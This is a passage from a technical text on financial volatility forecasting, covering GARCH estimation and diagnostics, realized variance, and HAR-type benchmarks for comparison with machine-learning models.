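For later days the squared innovation is still unknown, but its expected value is the variance forecast for that day. Each further step therefore multiplies the previous forecast by $\alpha+\beta$ and adds $\omega$. In terms of the distance from the long-run variance,

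$$E[\sigma^2_{t+h}\mid\mathcal F_t]=\bar\sigma^2+(\alpha+\beta)^{h-1}(\sigma^2_{t+1}-\bar\sigma^2).$$

The forecast for day 22 is $1+0.98^{21}\times0.64$, or about 1.42. The excess over the long-run variance halves in $\log 0.5/\log 0.98$, or about 34 days. The weight on each squared innovation halves in less than seven days, but the forecast returns to the long-run variance more slowly because a high variance makes further large innovations likely.

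If $\alpha+\beta=1$, the model is an integrated GARCH (IGARCH), and its forecasts rise by $\omega$ with each day of the horizon and never return to a long-run level. The table compares the example with an otherwise identical model in which $\beta$ is 0.92.

| Days ahead | $\beta=0.90$, sum 0.98 | $\beta=0.92$, sum 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| 22 | 1.42 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 3.64 |

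The two models' variance forecasts are almost identical one day ahead, but 100 days ahead one is more than three times the other. Evidence that a GARCH model forecasts tomorrow's variance well therefore does not show that it will be accurate over several months.

The variance forecast for a 22-day return is the sum of the 22 daily variance forecasts. Summing works here because the daily innovations are uncorrelated and the mean is constant. It does not work for the VAR forecasts of cumulated changes discussed earlier. The total is 33.5, which corresponds to a volatility of 5.8 percent, compared with 4.7 percent in normal times. The common shortcut of multiplying the next day's variance by 22 gives 36.1 because it ignores the expected decline in variance.

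### Squared returns as an ARMA process

The GARCH equation also implies a forecasting model for squared innovations. Let $v_t=e_t^2-\sigma_t^2$ be the unpredictable part of the squared innovation. Replacing each variance by $e^2-v$ gives

$$e_{t+1}^2=\omega+(\alpha+\beta)e_t^2+v_{t+1}-\beta v_t.$$

This is an ARMA(1,1), an autoregression with one lag of the error added. The autoregressive coefficient is $\alpha+\beta$, so the autocorrelations of squared innovations decline by 2 percent a day in the example. With normal innovations, the first autocorrelation is 0.21, the value Engle found for his portfolio of shares and bonds. At a lag of fifteen days, the autocorrelation is 0.15 in the example but was 0.083 in Engle's portfolio, so volatility appears to have been less persistent in his sample.

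Squared returns are very noisy measures of variance. Diebold and Lopez (1995) point out in *Modeling Volatility Dynamics* that if $z_t$ is standard normal, its square has a median of only 0.455, so the squared innovation is less than half the true variance on more than half of all days. Even a perfect variance forecast would look inaccurate against squared returns, so researchers prefer realized variance when they have intraday prices.

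### Maximizing the likelihood

The joint density of the returns is the product of each day's density given the past. If $z_t$ is normal, the logarithm of this product is

$$\log L=-\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log(2\pi)+\log\sigma_t^2+\frac{e_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right].$$

The last term penalizes variances that are too low and the logarithm penalizes those that are too high. On the day of the 3 percent surprise, the two terms add up to 9.0 for a variance of 1, to 3.2 for a variance of 9 and to 4.7 for a variance of 100. The sum has no closed-form maximum, so the user has to search for it numerically:

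1. Express returns in percent, estimate the mean and calculate the residuals $e_t$.
2. Choose trial values such as $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.90$, and set $\omega$ to 0.05 times the sample variance so that the implied long-run variance matches the data.
3. Set the first variance, $\sigma_1^2$, to the sample variance and calculate the others in date order.
4. Evaluate the log likelihood and let an optimizer adjust the parameters, keeping $\omega$ positive and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ non-negative.
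5. Repeat the search from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.
6. Put the last residual and variance into the GARCH equation to obtain the first forecast.

Scaling matters in the first step because using returns in decimals would change an $\omega$ of 0.02 to 0.000002 while leaving $\alpha$ at 0.08. Many optimizers work poorly when parameters differ this much in size, and may stop early. Estimating the mean separately is harmless for a symmetric model like GARCH(1,1) with symmetric innovations, but it is less suitable for the asymmetric models below and fails for GARCH-in-mean models, in which the variance affects the expected return.

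The effect of the starting variance is multiplied by $\beta$ each day. After 50 days, 0.5 percent of the effect remains if $\beta$ is 0.90, and 36 percent if $\beta$ is 0.98. Lee and Hansen (1994) prove in *Asymptotic Theory for the GARCH(1,1) Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator* that the starting value's influence on the likelihood vanishes in large samples, but warn that it may matter in small ones. In an out-of-sample test, the starting variance must come from the estimation window alone, because the variance of the whole dataset contains information about the test period.

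The likelihood can also be nearly flat or have several peaks. If different starting points lead to different estimates with almost the same likelihood, the data contain little information about the parameters. A careless user could then report whichever estimates the software reached, and the benchmark would depend on the program used. Bollerslev, Engle and Nelson conclude from simulations that reliable tests need at least about 200 observations. Forecasters usually have far more daily returns than that, but 200 monthly observations take almost 17 years to collect.

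### Why the returns need not be Gaussian

Daily returns have heavier tails than the normal distribution. GARCH accounts for some of this because mixing calm and turbulent days produces more extreme returns than a single normal distribution would. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, is 3 for a normal distribution and 4.4 for the returns in the example. The standardized innovations usually have heavy tails as well, so the Gaussian likelihood is wrong.

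Maximizing it can still give the right answer. Suppose that the true variance on some day is $h$ and the model's variance is $s$. The part of the expected loss that depends on $s$ is

$$\log s+\frac{h}{s},\qquad\text{with derivative}\qquad \frac1s-\frac{h}{s^2},$$

and it is smallest at $s=h$. The calculation uses the average squared innovation and nothing else about the distribution's shape. This is the reason for quasi-maximum likelihood, which uses a Gaussian likelihood without assuming that the data are Gaussian.

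Bollerslev and Wooldridge (1992), in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation and inference in dynamic models with time-varying covariances*, give the general result. With the mean equation taken as known, the contribution of day $t$ to the derivative of the log likelihood, called the score, is

$$\frac12\,\frac{\nabla\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,(z_t^2-1),$$

where $\nabla\sigma_t^2$ holds the derivatives of the variance with respect to the parameters. Given the past, its expected value is zero at the true parameters whenever the conditional mean and variance are correctly specified, because $z_t^2$ then averages one. The estimator is then generally consistent, meaning that it approaches the true parameters as the sample grows, and its errors are approximately normal in large samples.

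Estimates that maximize the likelihood are consistent and asymptotically normal under technical conditions that took years to verify for GARCH. Robin Lumsdaine's early proof required independent innovations from a symmetric distribution with a finite 32nd moment. Lee and Hansen needed much weaker assumptions for GARCH(1,1). They allowed the standardized innovations to be dependent over time as long as they are stationary and Nelson's condition holds in a slightly stronger form. Their proof of consistency requires a bound on a conditional moment just above the second, and their proof of asymptotic normality requires one on the fourth. If $\alpha+\beta<1$, the global maximum of the likelihood is consistent. For larger sums, they could show only that the likelihood has a consistent local maximum. Francq and Zakoïan (2004), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of pure GARCH and ARMA-GARCH processes*,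 proved consistency and asymptotic normality for models with more lags and for ARMA models with GARCH errors.

The fourth-moment condition affects how fast the estimator converges. *The efficiency of the estimators of the parameters in GARCH processes* cites a result by István Berkes and Lajos Horváth that convergence is slower than the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate if some moment of the innovations below the fourth is infinite, as with a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. More data still improve the estimates in such cases, but by less than the standard formulas imply.

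Non-normality also affects the standard errors. Let $A$ be the average outer product of the scores and $B$ the average of minus the second derivatives of the log likelihood. The robust covariance matrix of the estimates is

$$\frac1T B^{-1}AB^{-1},$$

whereas ordinary maximum likelihood uses $B^{-1}/T$. Bollerslev and Wooldridge show how to calculate the robust version from first derivatives alone, which avoids unstable numerical second derivatives. If the standardized innovations have constant kurtosis $\kappa$, the robust variances of the GARCH parameters are $(\kappa-1)/2$ times the ordinary ones. With a kurtosis of 6, the correct standard errors are 58 percent larger.

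All these results assume that the GARCH equation is true. Lee and Hansen call this unsatisfactory, since most applied work treats the equation as an approximation. Nelson showed in 1992, however, that even misspecified ARCH models can track the true variance closely when observations are frequent, the variance moves smoothly and the tails are not too heavy. This supports using GARCH to estimate today's volatility, though not necessarily to forecast volatility months ahead.

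### When β disappears from the model

If $\alpha=0$, surprises do not affect the variance, and a variance that starts at its long-run level stays at $\omega/(1-\beta)$. The pairs $\omega=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\omega=0.02$, $\beta=0.98$ both give a variance of 1, so they fit any dataset equally well. The data can determine only the ratio $\omega/(1-\beta)$, so $\beta$ is not identified.

A small positive $\alpha$ causes almost the same problem. Ma, Nelson and Startz (2007), in *Spurious Inference in the GARCH (1,1) Model When It Is Weakly Identified*, simulated 1,000 datasets for each of several parameter settings, with the true $\beta$ equal to zero. A t-test at the 5 percent level should reject $\beta = 0$ in 5 percent of these datasets. The table shows how often the test rejected it.

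| True $\alpha$ | 500 observations | 1,000 observations | 5,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 46% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 41% | 36% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 31% | 21% | 9% |

With $\alpha=0.01$ and 1,000 observations, the median estimate of $\beta$ was 0.32. The median reported standard error was also 0.32, about half the actual standard deviation of the estimates. Large estimates tended to come with small standard errors, so they looked precise. A researcher could easily conclude that volatility is persistent when it is nearly constant.

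Likelihood ratio tests, which compare the fit with and without $\beta$, rejected the true value in only 11 percent of the same datasets. The Bayesian information criterion wrongly selected GARCH(1,1) over ARCH(1) in 3 percent. Both are therefore much more reliable than the t-statistic on $\beta$. The problem is least serious for long daily samples with clear volatility clustering and most serious for short monthly or quarterly samples.

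Engle's Lagrange multiplier test is a useful first step because it requires no GARCH estimation. The test statistic is the number of observations times the R² from a regression of the squared residuals on a constant and $q$ of their own lags. Without ARCH effects, it follows a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom in large samples. With 1,000 observations, five lags and an R² of 0.02, the statistic is 20, well above the 5 percent critical value of 11.1. A missing variable or neglected nonlinearity in the mean equation can also cause a rejection, so a rejection does not prove that the variance changes.

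### Losses, gains and heavy tails

GARCH(1,1) responds equally to gains and losses, but share prices tend to become more volatile after losses, a pattern known as the leverage effect. A fall in a company's share price raises its debt relative to its equity, which makes the shares riskier, though Fischer Black argued in 1976 that the increase in volatility is too large for debt alone to explain.

The GJR model, named after Lawrence Glosten, Ravi Jagannathan and David Runkle, adds an extra coefficient for losses:

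$$\sigma^2_{t+1}=\omega+(\alpha+\gamma I_t)e_t^2+\beta\sigma_t^2,$$

where $I_t$ is 1 if $e_t$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose that $\alpha=0.03$, $\gamma=0.10$, and the other parameters stay at 0.02 and 0.90. With symmetric innovations, half the variance comes from losses, so persistence is $\alpha+\gamma/2+\beta=0.98$, and the long-run variance is again 1. A surprise gain of 3 percent now raises the next day's variance to 1.19, while an equal loss raises it to 2.09. The symmetric model's 1.64 is the average of the two.

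Nelson's exponential GARCH (EGARCH) models the logarithm of the variance instead:

$$\log\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+\beta\log\sigma_t^2+\theta z_t+\gamma\left(|z_t|-E|z_t|\right).$$

The variance is positive for any parameter values. With $\omega=0$, $\theta=-0.08$, $\gamma=0.15$ and a current variance of 1, a loss of three standard deviations raises the next variance to 1.77, while an equal gain raises it to 1.09. Forecasts beyond one day need more care than in GARCH or GJR because taking the exponential of an average log variance understates the average variance, so many users simulate future paths and average the variances.

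For share indices, a benchmark should include at least one of these two models. If a machine-learning model receives signed returns and beats only the symmetric GARCH, much of its advantage may come from the leverage effect. The case for asymmetry is weaker for exchange rates, because a fall in one currency is a rise in the other.

Heavy tails call for a different change, to the distribution of $z_t$. In 1987 Bollerslev proposed a Student-t distribution rescaled to have a variance of one, with density

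$$f(z)=\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)\sqrt{\pi(\nu-2)}}\left(1+\frac{z^2}{\nu-2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

The user estimates the degrees of freedom, $\nu>2$, with the other parameters. The kurtosis is $3(\nu-2)/(\nu-4)$ for $\nu>4$, so it is 6 when $\nu=6$. A move of more than four standard deviations occurs about once in 63 years of trading with a normal distribution, but about once every year and a half with $\nu=6$. This difference matters a great deal when estimating the risk of large losses.

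The choice of distribution matters less for the variance forecast itself, because it affects that forecast only through the estimated parameters. The Student-t likelihood gives extreme returns less influence on those parameters and can be more precise if the distribution is right, but the general consistency result for the Gaussian likelihood does not carry over if the distribution is wrong. Bollerslev, Engle and Nelson report that the Gaussian estimator comes close to exact maximum likelihood when the innovations are symmetric, but can lose considerable precision when they are skewed. *Improved estimation of dynamic models of conditional means and variances* (2024) also reports simulations showing that alternative estimators can offer non-trivial gains over the Gaussian one. A sensible benchmark uses Gaussian quasi-maximum likelihood for variance forecasts and adds a Student-t version for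 forecasts of the whole distribution.

### Several returns, and a VAR with GARCH errors

A multivariate GARCH model forecasts the whole covariance matrix of several returns, which an investor needs to calculate the risk of a portfolio. The most general version lets every variance and covariance depend on all the past ones. For ten returns with one lag of each kind, it has 6,105 parameters by Diebold and Lopez's formula. If each variance and covariance depends only on its own past, the number falls to 165. Ten separate GARCH(1,1) models joined by constant correlations have 75, and a model in which one common GARCH factor drives all ten returns has 23. Engle's later dynamic conditional correlation model lets the correlations change and has only two more parameters than the constant-correlation model. In every version, the forecast matrix has to be positive definite, or some portfolio would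 have a variance of zero or less.

The same models can describe the innovations of a VAR. The VAR equations then forecast the variables, and the GARCH equations forecast how large the errors will be. In a VAR(1), the covariance matrix of the two-step error becomes

$$E[\Sigma_{t+2}\mid\mathcal F_t]+A\Sigma_{t+1}A',$$

where $\Sigma_{t+1}$ is the covariance matrix of next period's innovations. In the earlier two-variable example, the two-step error variance of the first variable was 1.31. If the innovation variances and covariance are now twice their usual size and expected to fall by 1 percent by the following period, it is 2.60, and the forecast interval should be 41 percent wider.

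Least squares estimates the VAR coefficients consistently if the innovations follow a stationary GARCH process, but it can be much less efficient than a method that gives volatile periods less weight. Its conventional standard errors are generally wrong, as are those used in tests for autocorrelation. For returns that follow the GARCH example, the true standard error of the first autocorrelation is about 30 percent larger than the usual $1/\sqrt T$. With 1,000 observations, this raises the 5 percent threshold from 0.062 to 0.081, and a user who ignores the difference may add lags to capture a pattern that does not exist.

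### Checking a fitted model

The main diagnostic is the series of standardized residuals, $\hat z_t=\hat e_t/\hat\sigma_t$. If the model is adequate, neither they nor their squares should be autocorrelated. As in a VAR, autocorrelated residuals suggest a problem with the mean equation, while autocorrelated squares suggest remaining volatility clustering. A correlation between negative residuals and the next day's squared residuals suggests a leverage effect. Heavy tails alone are not evidence against the variance equation.

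The Ljung–Box statistic tests the first $m$ autocorrelations of the squares together:

$$Q=T(T+2)\sum_{\tau=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_\tau^2}{T-\tau}.$$

Diebold and Lopez recommend comparing the statistic with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are $m$ minus the number of estimated GARCH parameters, because fitting the model removes some of the autocorrelation. Suppose a model with three estimated parameters is fitted to 2,000 observations, and the first ten autocorrelations are all 0.03. The statistic is 18.1, just below the 5 percent critical value of 18.3 for ten degrees of freedom but well above the value of 14.1 for seven. Without the correction, the user would accept a model that leaves some clustering unexplained. The BDS test, a more general test for dependence, also rejects bad GARCH models too rarely unless the user obtains its critical values by simulation.

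A model can pass these tests and still miss calendar effects. Kenneth French and Richard Roll found that US share prices were 70 times more volatile per hour while the market was open than while it was closed. A return from Friday to Monday therefore has a somewhat higher variance than one from Monday to Tuesday, but much less than three times as high, even though it spans three days. Volatility also rises around company earnings announcements, whose dates are often public. GARCH(1,1) uses only past returns, so a machine-learning model with a calendar has more information. Adding the same calendar variables to the GARCH equation makes the comparison fairer.

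A model that fits the sample better does not necessarily forecast better. In 1990 Adrian Pagan and William Schwert modelled the variance of US share returns with flexible nonparametric methods, which estimate the shape of the variance function instead of fixing it in advance. Some in-sample evidence favoured these methods over GARCH and EGARCH, but their performance deteriorated out of sample. Modern neural networks are far more capable, but they still need the same out-of-sample test. That includes networks with GARCH built in, such as the recurrent network in *Unified GARCH-Recurrent Neural Networks in Financial Volatility Forecasting* (Wei, Yang and Cui, 2025), which contains the GARCH(1,1) equation.

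### Breaks that look like persistence

Estimates of $\alpha+\beta$ from daily returns are often very close to one. Taken literally, this means that shocks to volatility last for months or years. It can also mean that the long-run variance changed during the sample and the model did not allow for it.

Suppose that returns have a variance of 0.5 for 1,000 days and 2 for the next 1,000, with normal innovations and no clustering within either period. Because large squared returns occur mostly in the second half, the full-sample autocorrelation of squared returns is about 0.12 at a lag of one day and still about 0.11 at fifty days. In a GARCH model, this autocorrelation is multiplied by $\alpha+\beta$ for each additional day of lag, so $\alpha+\beta$ must be about 0.999 to match the data. That implies that shocks to variance have a half-life of almost 700 trading days, although no individual shock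 in these data has any lasting effect.

Hillebrand (2005) shows in *Neglecting parameter changes in GARCH models* that this happens with all common GARCH estimators. If the parameters change and the user ignores it, the estimated sum tends towards one, and the bias is large in finite samples. Hillebrand (2004), in *Neglecting Parameter Changes in Autoregressive Models*, found the same effect in a VAR, where ignored changes produce an apparent unit root, and concluded that autoregressive models are inadequate for series in which such changes are possible. That conclusion is too strict for a one-day variance forecast, since a nearly integrated GARCH still adapts to a new level by putting most of its weight on recent squared returns. It is justified for long horizons and for any claim about how long shocks last.

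Diebold and Lopez give another reason to doubt that volatility is truly integrated. Returns over longer periods, such as months, are closer to normally distributed than daily returns. A GARCH process with finite variance reproduces this pattern, but Diebold and Lopez conjecture that an integrated process, whose variance is infinite, does not.

Estimating the model separately on parts of the sample can reveal breaks. If $\alpha+\beta$ is 0.99 overall but 0.95 in each half, with very different long-run variances, a break is the more likely explanation for the high overall value. *Detecting changes in GARCH(1,1) processes without assuming stationarity* (Horváth and Wang, 2025) provides a formal test that remains valid even if the process is explosive. In a forecasting comparison, the simplest safeguard is to run the GARCH benchmark with both an expanding and a rolling window and record $\alpha+\beta$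 at each forecast origin. The rolling window must contain several years of daily returns to estimate $\beta$ with any precision.

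## Measuring volatility from intraday data and the HAR benchmark

The variance that a GARCH model forecasts is unobservable, even after the day has ended. The day's squared innovation is an unbiased but very noisy measure of it.

By the late 1990s, many studies had reported that GARCH forecasts explained only a few percent of the variation in squared returns, and some researchers doubted that the models had much practical value. In *Answering the Skeptics*, Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) calculated how much of this variation the true model could explain, given that squared returns are a noisy measure of volatility.

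### How well the true model can score

The studies regressed squared innovations on the variance forecast and reported the R². Suppose that GARCH(1,1) is the true model and the forecaster knows its parameters. The forecast then misses only $v_t=e_t^2-\sigma_t^2$, which is pure noise. Substituting this into the GARCH equation gives an AR(1) for the variance:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+(\alpha+\beta)\sigma_t^2+\alpha v_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\sigma^2)=\frac{\alpha^2}{1-(\alpha+\beta)^2}\operatorname{Var}(v).$$

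The R² is the variance of the forecast divided by the variance of the squared innovation:

$$R^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\sigma^2)}{\operatorname{Var}(\sigma^2)+\operatorname{Var}(v)}=\frac{\alpha^2}{1-\beta^2-2\alpha\beta}.$$

With the earlier values of $\alpha=0.08$ and $\beta=0.90$, the R² is 0.0064/0.046, or about 14 percent. The formula holds only if returns have finite kurtosis, in which case the R² is below one divided by the kurtosis of $z_t$. Normal innovations have a kurtosis of 3, so the true model explains less than a third of the variation in squared returns, whatever its parameters.

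Andersen and Bollerslev fitted GARCH(1,1) to five years of daily exchange rates and forecast daily volatility over the following year. The formula implied an R² of 6.4 percent for the Deutschmark against the dollar and 9.6 percent for the yen. They then kept the same forecasts but measured the outcome with the sum of squared returns over shorter intervals instead of the squared daily return.

| Returns used to measure the outcome | R², Deutschmark | R², yen |
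|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| 8-hour | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| Hourly | 0.331 | 0.237 |
| 5-minute | 0.479 | 0.392 |

The forecasts were far better than they appear in the first row. But one year is a short test, and omitting the two most volatile days raised the last figure for the yen from 0.392 to 0.456. Some loss functions still rank forecasts correctly on average when the volatility measure is noisy but unbiased, although separating two good models then takes many more observations.

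### Realized variance

The sum of squared intraday returns is the realized variance. With $n$ returns $r_{t,i}$ on day $t$, it is

$$RV_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_{t,i}^2.$$

If the variance is constant within the day and the returns are independent and normal, the standard error of $RV_t$ computed from $n$ returns is $\sqrt{2/n}$ times the true variance. With a single daily return, the standard error is 141 percent of the true variance. US shares trade for six and a half hours a day, which gives 78 five-minute returns or 390 one-minute returns. The standard error is 16 percent with five-minute returns and 7 percent with one-minute returns. Finer sampling does not improve the estimate of the average return, because the intraday returns always add up to the same daily return.

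Trading frictions limit how finely one can sample. Buyers pay the ask price and sellers receive the slightly lower bid, so recorded prices bounce between the two even when the share's value has not changed. Suppose these frictions add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02 percent to each recorded price. Every return contains two of these errors, which add 0.0008 to its expected square. If the true daily variance is 1, the sum of squared returns overstates it on average by 0.06 with five-minute returns, 0.31 with one-minute returns and almost 19 with one-second returns.

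A signature plot, which shows average realized variance against the sampling interval, reveals this bias as a rise at the shortest intervals. A five-minute interval is the usual compromise. Liu, Patton and Sheppard (2015), in *Does anything beat 5-minute RV?*, compared more than 400 estimators on 31 assets and found little evidence that any outperformed five-minute realized variance when it was the benchmark. For thinly traded shares, a realized kernel is a useful check because it also uses the products of neighbouring returns to correct for frictions.

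Jumps also complicate forecasting with realized variance. Without frictions, realized variance approaches the variance from continuous price movements plus the sum of squared jumps as the sampling interval shrinks. A 2 percent jump on a day that would otherwise have a variance of 1 raises realized variance to about 5. This correctly measures how much the price moved, but if jumps have little effect on later volatility, a model that treats all 5 units alike will overpredict the next day's variance.

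Realized variance normally excludes the overnight return on a share, whereas a GARCH model fitted to close-to-close returns forecasts the variance of the full 24 hours. If a quarter of that variance arises overnight, accurate GARCH forecasts will exceed realized variance by a third on average. The comparison is fair only if the user rescales the forecasts using past data, fits GARCH to open-to-close returns or adds the squared overnight return to realized variance.

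### Corsi's regression

Once variance is measurable, a forecaster can model it directly with a regression. Corsi (2009), in *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*, proposed the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model:

$$RV_{t+1}=c+\beta_dRV_t+\beta_wRV_t^{(w)}+\beta_mRV_t^{(m)}+\epsilon_{t+1}.$$

Here $RV_t^{(w)}$ and $RV_t^{(m)}$ are the averages of realized variance over the latest 5 and 22 trading days, including today. Corsi estimated the equation on the square root of realized variance, but it has the same form for the variance or its logarithm. He included the three terms to reflect the different horizons of day traders, investors who rebalance weekly, and institutions that trade monthly or less often. The model can forecast well whether or not this explanation is right.

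Take $c=0.05$, $\beta_d=0.35$, $\beta_w=0.35$ and $\beta_m=0.25$, which imply a long-run variance of 0.05/0.05 = 1. If today's realized variance is 4, the weekly average is 2 and the monthly average is 1.2, the forecast for tomorrow is

$$0.05+0.35\times4+0.35\times2+0.25\times1.2=2.45.$$

The HAR is an autoregression with 22 lags whose coefficients take only three distinct values. In the example, these are 0.43 for today, 0.08 for each of the four days before and 0.01 for each of the remaining 17. The user estimates four parameters by least squares, including the intercept, instead of 23. Corsi's tests rejected these restrictions for all three of his series, but the HAR still had a better BIC than the unrestricted version.

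### Slowly decaying dependence

The autocorrelations of realized variance start high and decline slowly, over months. An AR(1) cannot match both features. With the coefficients above, a surprise in today's variance raises the forecast for tomorrow by 43 percent of the surprise, the forecast for ten days ahead by 17 percent, and the forecast for sixty days ahead by about 11 percent. An AR(1) that also retained 43 percent after one day would retain 0.02 percent after ten. The HAR combines a fast response through its daily term with a slow one through its weekly and monthly averages. Its autocorrelations eventually decline at a constant rate, as those of an AR(1) do, but over the horizons that matter to most forecasters they are hard to distinguish from those in the data.

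In Corsi's out-of-sample tests on S&P 500 futures, the HAR's advantage over an autoregression with three lags was larger at two weeks than at one day. One day ahead, the HAR explained 70 percent of the variation in realized volatility and the autoregression 68 percent. For total volatility over two weeks, the HAR explained 63 percent and the autoregression 41 percent.

An autoregressive fractionally integrated moving-average (ARFIMA) model builds in the slow decay directly. Kilic (2026), in *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, uses a version with three main parameters:

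$$(1-L)^d(y_t-\mu)=(1+\theta L)\epsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is realized volatility and $L$ shifts a series back by one day. Setting $d=1$ would difference the series, and $d=0$ would leave it alone. A fraction between 0 and 0.5 gives a stationary series with long memory, meaning that its autocorrelations decline as a power of the lag. With $d=0.4$ and $\theta=0$, they are 0.67 at one day, 0.42 at ten days and 0.27 at a hundred. In the earlier GARCH example, the autocorrelation of squared returns falls by 84 percent between lags of ten and a hundred days, compared with 37 percent here.

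Expanding $(1-L)^d$ gives an autoregression with infinitely many lags, whose coefficients begin 0.40, 0.12 and 0.064 when $d = 0.4$. ARFIMA therefore needs a long history and is harder to estimate than the HAR. Corsi's version used 1,000 lags, and its two-week forecasts for the S&P 500 were about as accurate as the HAR's. The comparison favoured ARFIMA, however, because he estimated $d$ on the whole sample, including the test period. Changes in the long-run variance can also look like long memory, just as they push $\alpha+\beta$ towards one in a GARCH model, so a high estimate of $d$ does not prove that individual shocks last for months.

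### Models with regimes

Volatility may respond differently to its past values in calm and turbulent markets. A threshold HAR switches coefficients when an observed variable, such as last week's volatility, crosses an estimated level. In Kilic's version, only the intercept and the daily coefficient switch, which keeps the number of parameters small. A smooth-transition HAR moves gradually between the two sets of coefficients.

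A Markov-switching HAR treats the regime as unobserved. It has a fixed probability of moving from each regime to the other, and the user calculates the probability of each regime from the data so far. If the calm regime implies a volatility of 1 percent and the turbulent regime 2.5 percent, and the probability of turbulence is 0.3, the forecast is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.45 percent. The probabilities must use only data up to the forecast origin. Software often also reports smoothed probabilities, which use the whole sample and would leak later information into the test.

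Markov-switching HAR and ARFIMA models are useful benchmarks because a neural network can beat the plain HAR just by learning regimes or long memory, which these models already capture. In Kilic's comparison, the Markov-switching HAR forecast best one day ahead, and ARFIMA was generally best a month ahead.

### Extensions that use more of the intraday data

The HAR has several linear extensions. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev, 2022) includes three of them as benchmarks. One, the LevHAR, adds past negative returns, averaged over a day, a week and a month, to capture the leverage effect. Another, the semivariance HAR, splits today's realized variance into the parts from negative and positive intraday returns and gives each its own coefficient.

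The HARQ allows for measurement error. It replaces $\beta_d$ with

$$\beta_d+\beta_Q\sqrt{RQ_t},\qquad RQ_t=\frac n3\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_{t,i}^4.$$

The realized quarticity, $RQ_t$, is large when realized variance is imprecise, and $\beta_Q$ is normally negative, so the model gives less weight to a noisy day. With $\beta_d=0.6$ and $\beta_Q=-0.04$, the daily coefficient is 0.56 when $\sqrt{RQ_t}$ is 1 and 0.40 when it is 5.

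Realized GARCH, which Peter Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2012, connects realized variance to the conditional variance of the daily return. A simple logarithmic version is

$$\log\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+\beta\log\sigma_t^2+\gamma\log RV_t,$$
$$\log RV_t=\xi+\varphi\log\sigma_t^2+\tau(z_t)+u_t.$$

The second equation treats realized variance as a noisy measurement. Its intercept can absorb the missing overnight variance, $\tau(z_t)$ lets losses and gains have different effects, and $u_t$ is the measurement error. With $\gamma=0.4$, doubling today's realized variance raises tomorrow's variance by 32 percent. The model forecasts the distribution of the daily return as well as realized variance, so it is a natural benchmark for measures of large losses. It is weaker at long horizons because its dependence still decays at a constant rate. Huang, Liu and Wang (2015), in *Modeling Long Memory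 Volatility Using Realized Measures of Volatility*, found that it does not capture the long memory in volatility and added HAR terms to correct this.

### Estimating a HAR that is hard to beat

Least squares on raw realized variance estimates the HAR poorly because a few crisis days dominate the fit, as the pandemic months do in a VAR. Clements and Preve (2019), in *A Practical Guide to Harnessing the HAR Volatility Model*, compared remedies on the S&P 500 from 1997 to 2013, using a rolling window of 1,000 days. The table gives the average QLIKE divided by that of the standard HAR. QLIKE is a loss that depends on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so lower values are better.

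| Version | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARQ, least squares | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| HAR in logarithms | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| HAR, weights 1/fitted variance | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| HAR, weights 1/realized variance | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Using a better estimator or taking logarithms improved the HAR's forecasts much more than adding the HARQ's extra term. A network that reduces QLIKE by 10 percent relative to the standard HAR has therefore improved the forecasts no more than a user could by taking logarithms.

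Logarithms work because they make the data much more symmetric. The skewness of realized variance in this sample fell from above 10 to 0.5. Quiroz, Tafakori and Manner (2024), in *Forecasting realized covariances using HAR-type models*, also strongly preferred logarithms for the variances of 30 shares. The forecast needs a correction on the way back, however. If the model predicts a log variance of $m$ and its errors are normal with variance $s^2$, the expected variance is

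$$\exp(m+s^2/2).$$

With $s^2=0.4$, omitting the second term makes the forecast 18 percent too low.

Weighted least squares keeps the model linear and gives volatile days less influence. A sensible weight is the inverse of the fitted variance from a first least-squares regression, and *HARNet* (2022) also uses this weight. The inverse of realized variance did slightly better in the table, but it makes the weight depend on the outcome, which pulls forecasts down. If the variance is equally likely to be 1 or 3, this weighting leads to a forecast of 1.5 instead of the mean, 2. The best estimator also depends on the loss. *HARd to Beat* (Audrino and Chassot, 2024) tested several models on 1,445 US stocks and counted how often each was among those statistically indistinguishable from the best. Switching from ordinary to weighted least squares raised the HAR's rate from 22 to 73 percent under QLIKE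 but lowered it from 62 to 38 percent under squared error.

Audrino and Chassot also found that windows of about two and a half to four years worked best, and that accuracy deteriorated substantially when they re-estimated the model every two or five days instead of daily. The second result is surprising, since one more day barely changes a regression on 630 observations, and Kilic's rankings were much the same with quarterly as with annual re-estimation. But Audrino and Chassot fitted the HAR 460 times in less than two seconds, so there is no good reason not to re-estimate the benchmark daily.

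A HAR in levels can produce negative forecasts if some coefficients are negative, and the HARQ is especially prone to this. In the example above, if $\sqrt{RQ_t}$ reaches 25, the daily coefficient becomes −0.4, and a realized variance of 20 then contributes −8 to the forecast. Clements and Preve apply an "insanity filter", which in its usual form replaces any forecast outside the range of the estimation window with the window's average. That is a poor choice at the start of a crisis, when a forecast above every earlier value may be right. Setting a small positive floor and leaving high forecasts alone is safer, and modelling the logarithm of realized variance avoids negative forecasts altogether. The same rule should apply to the competing model.

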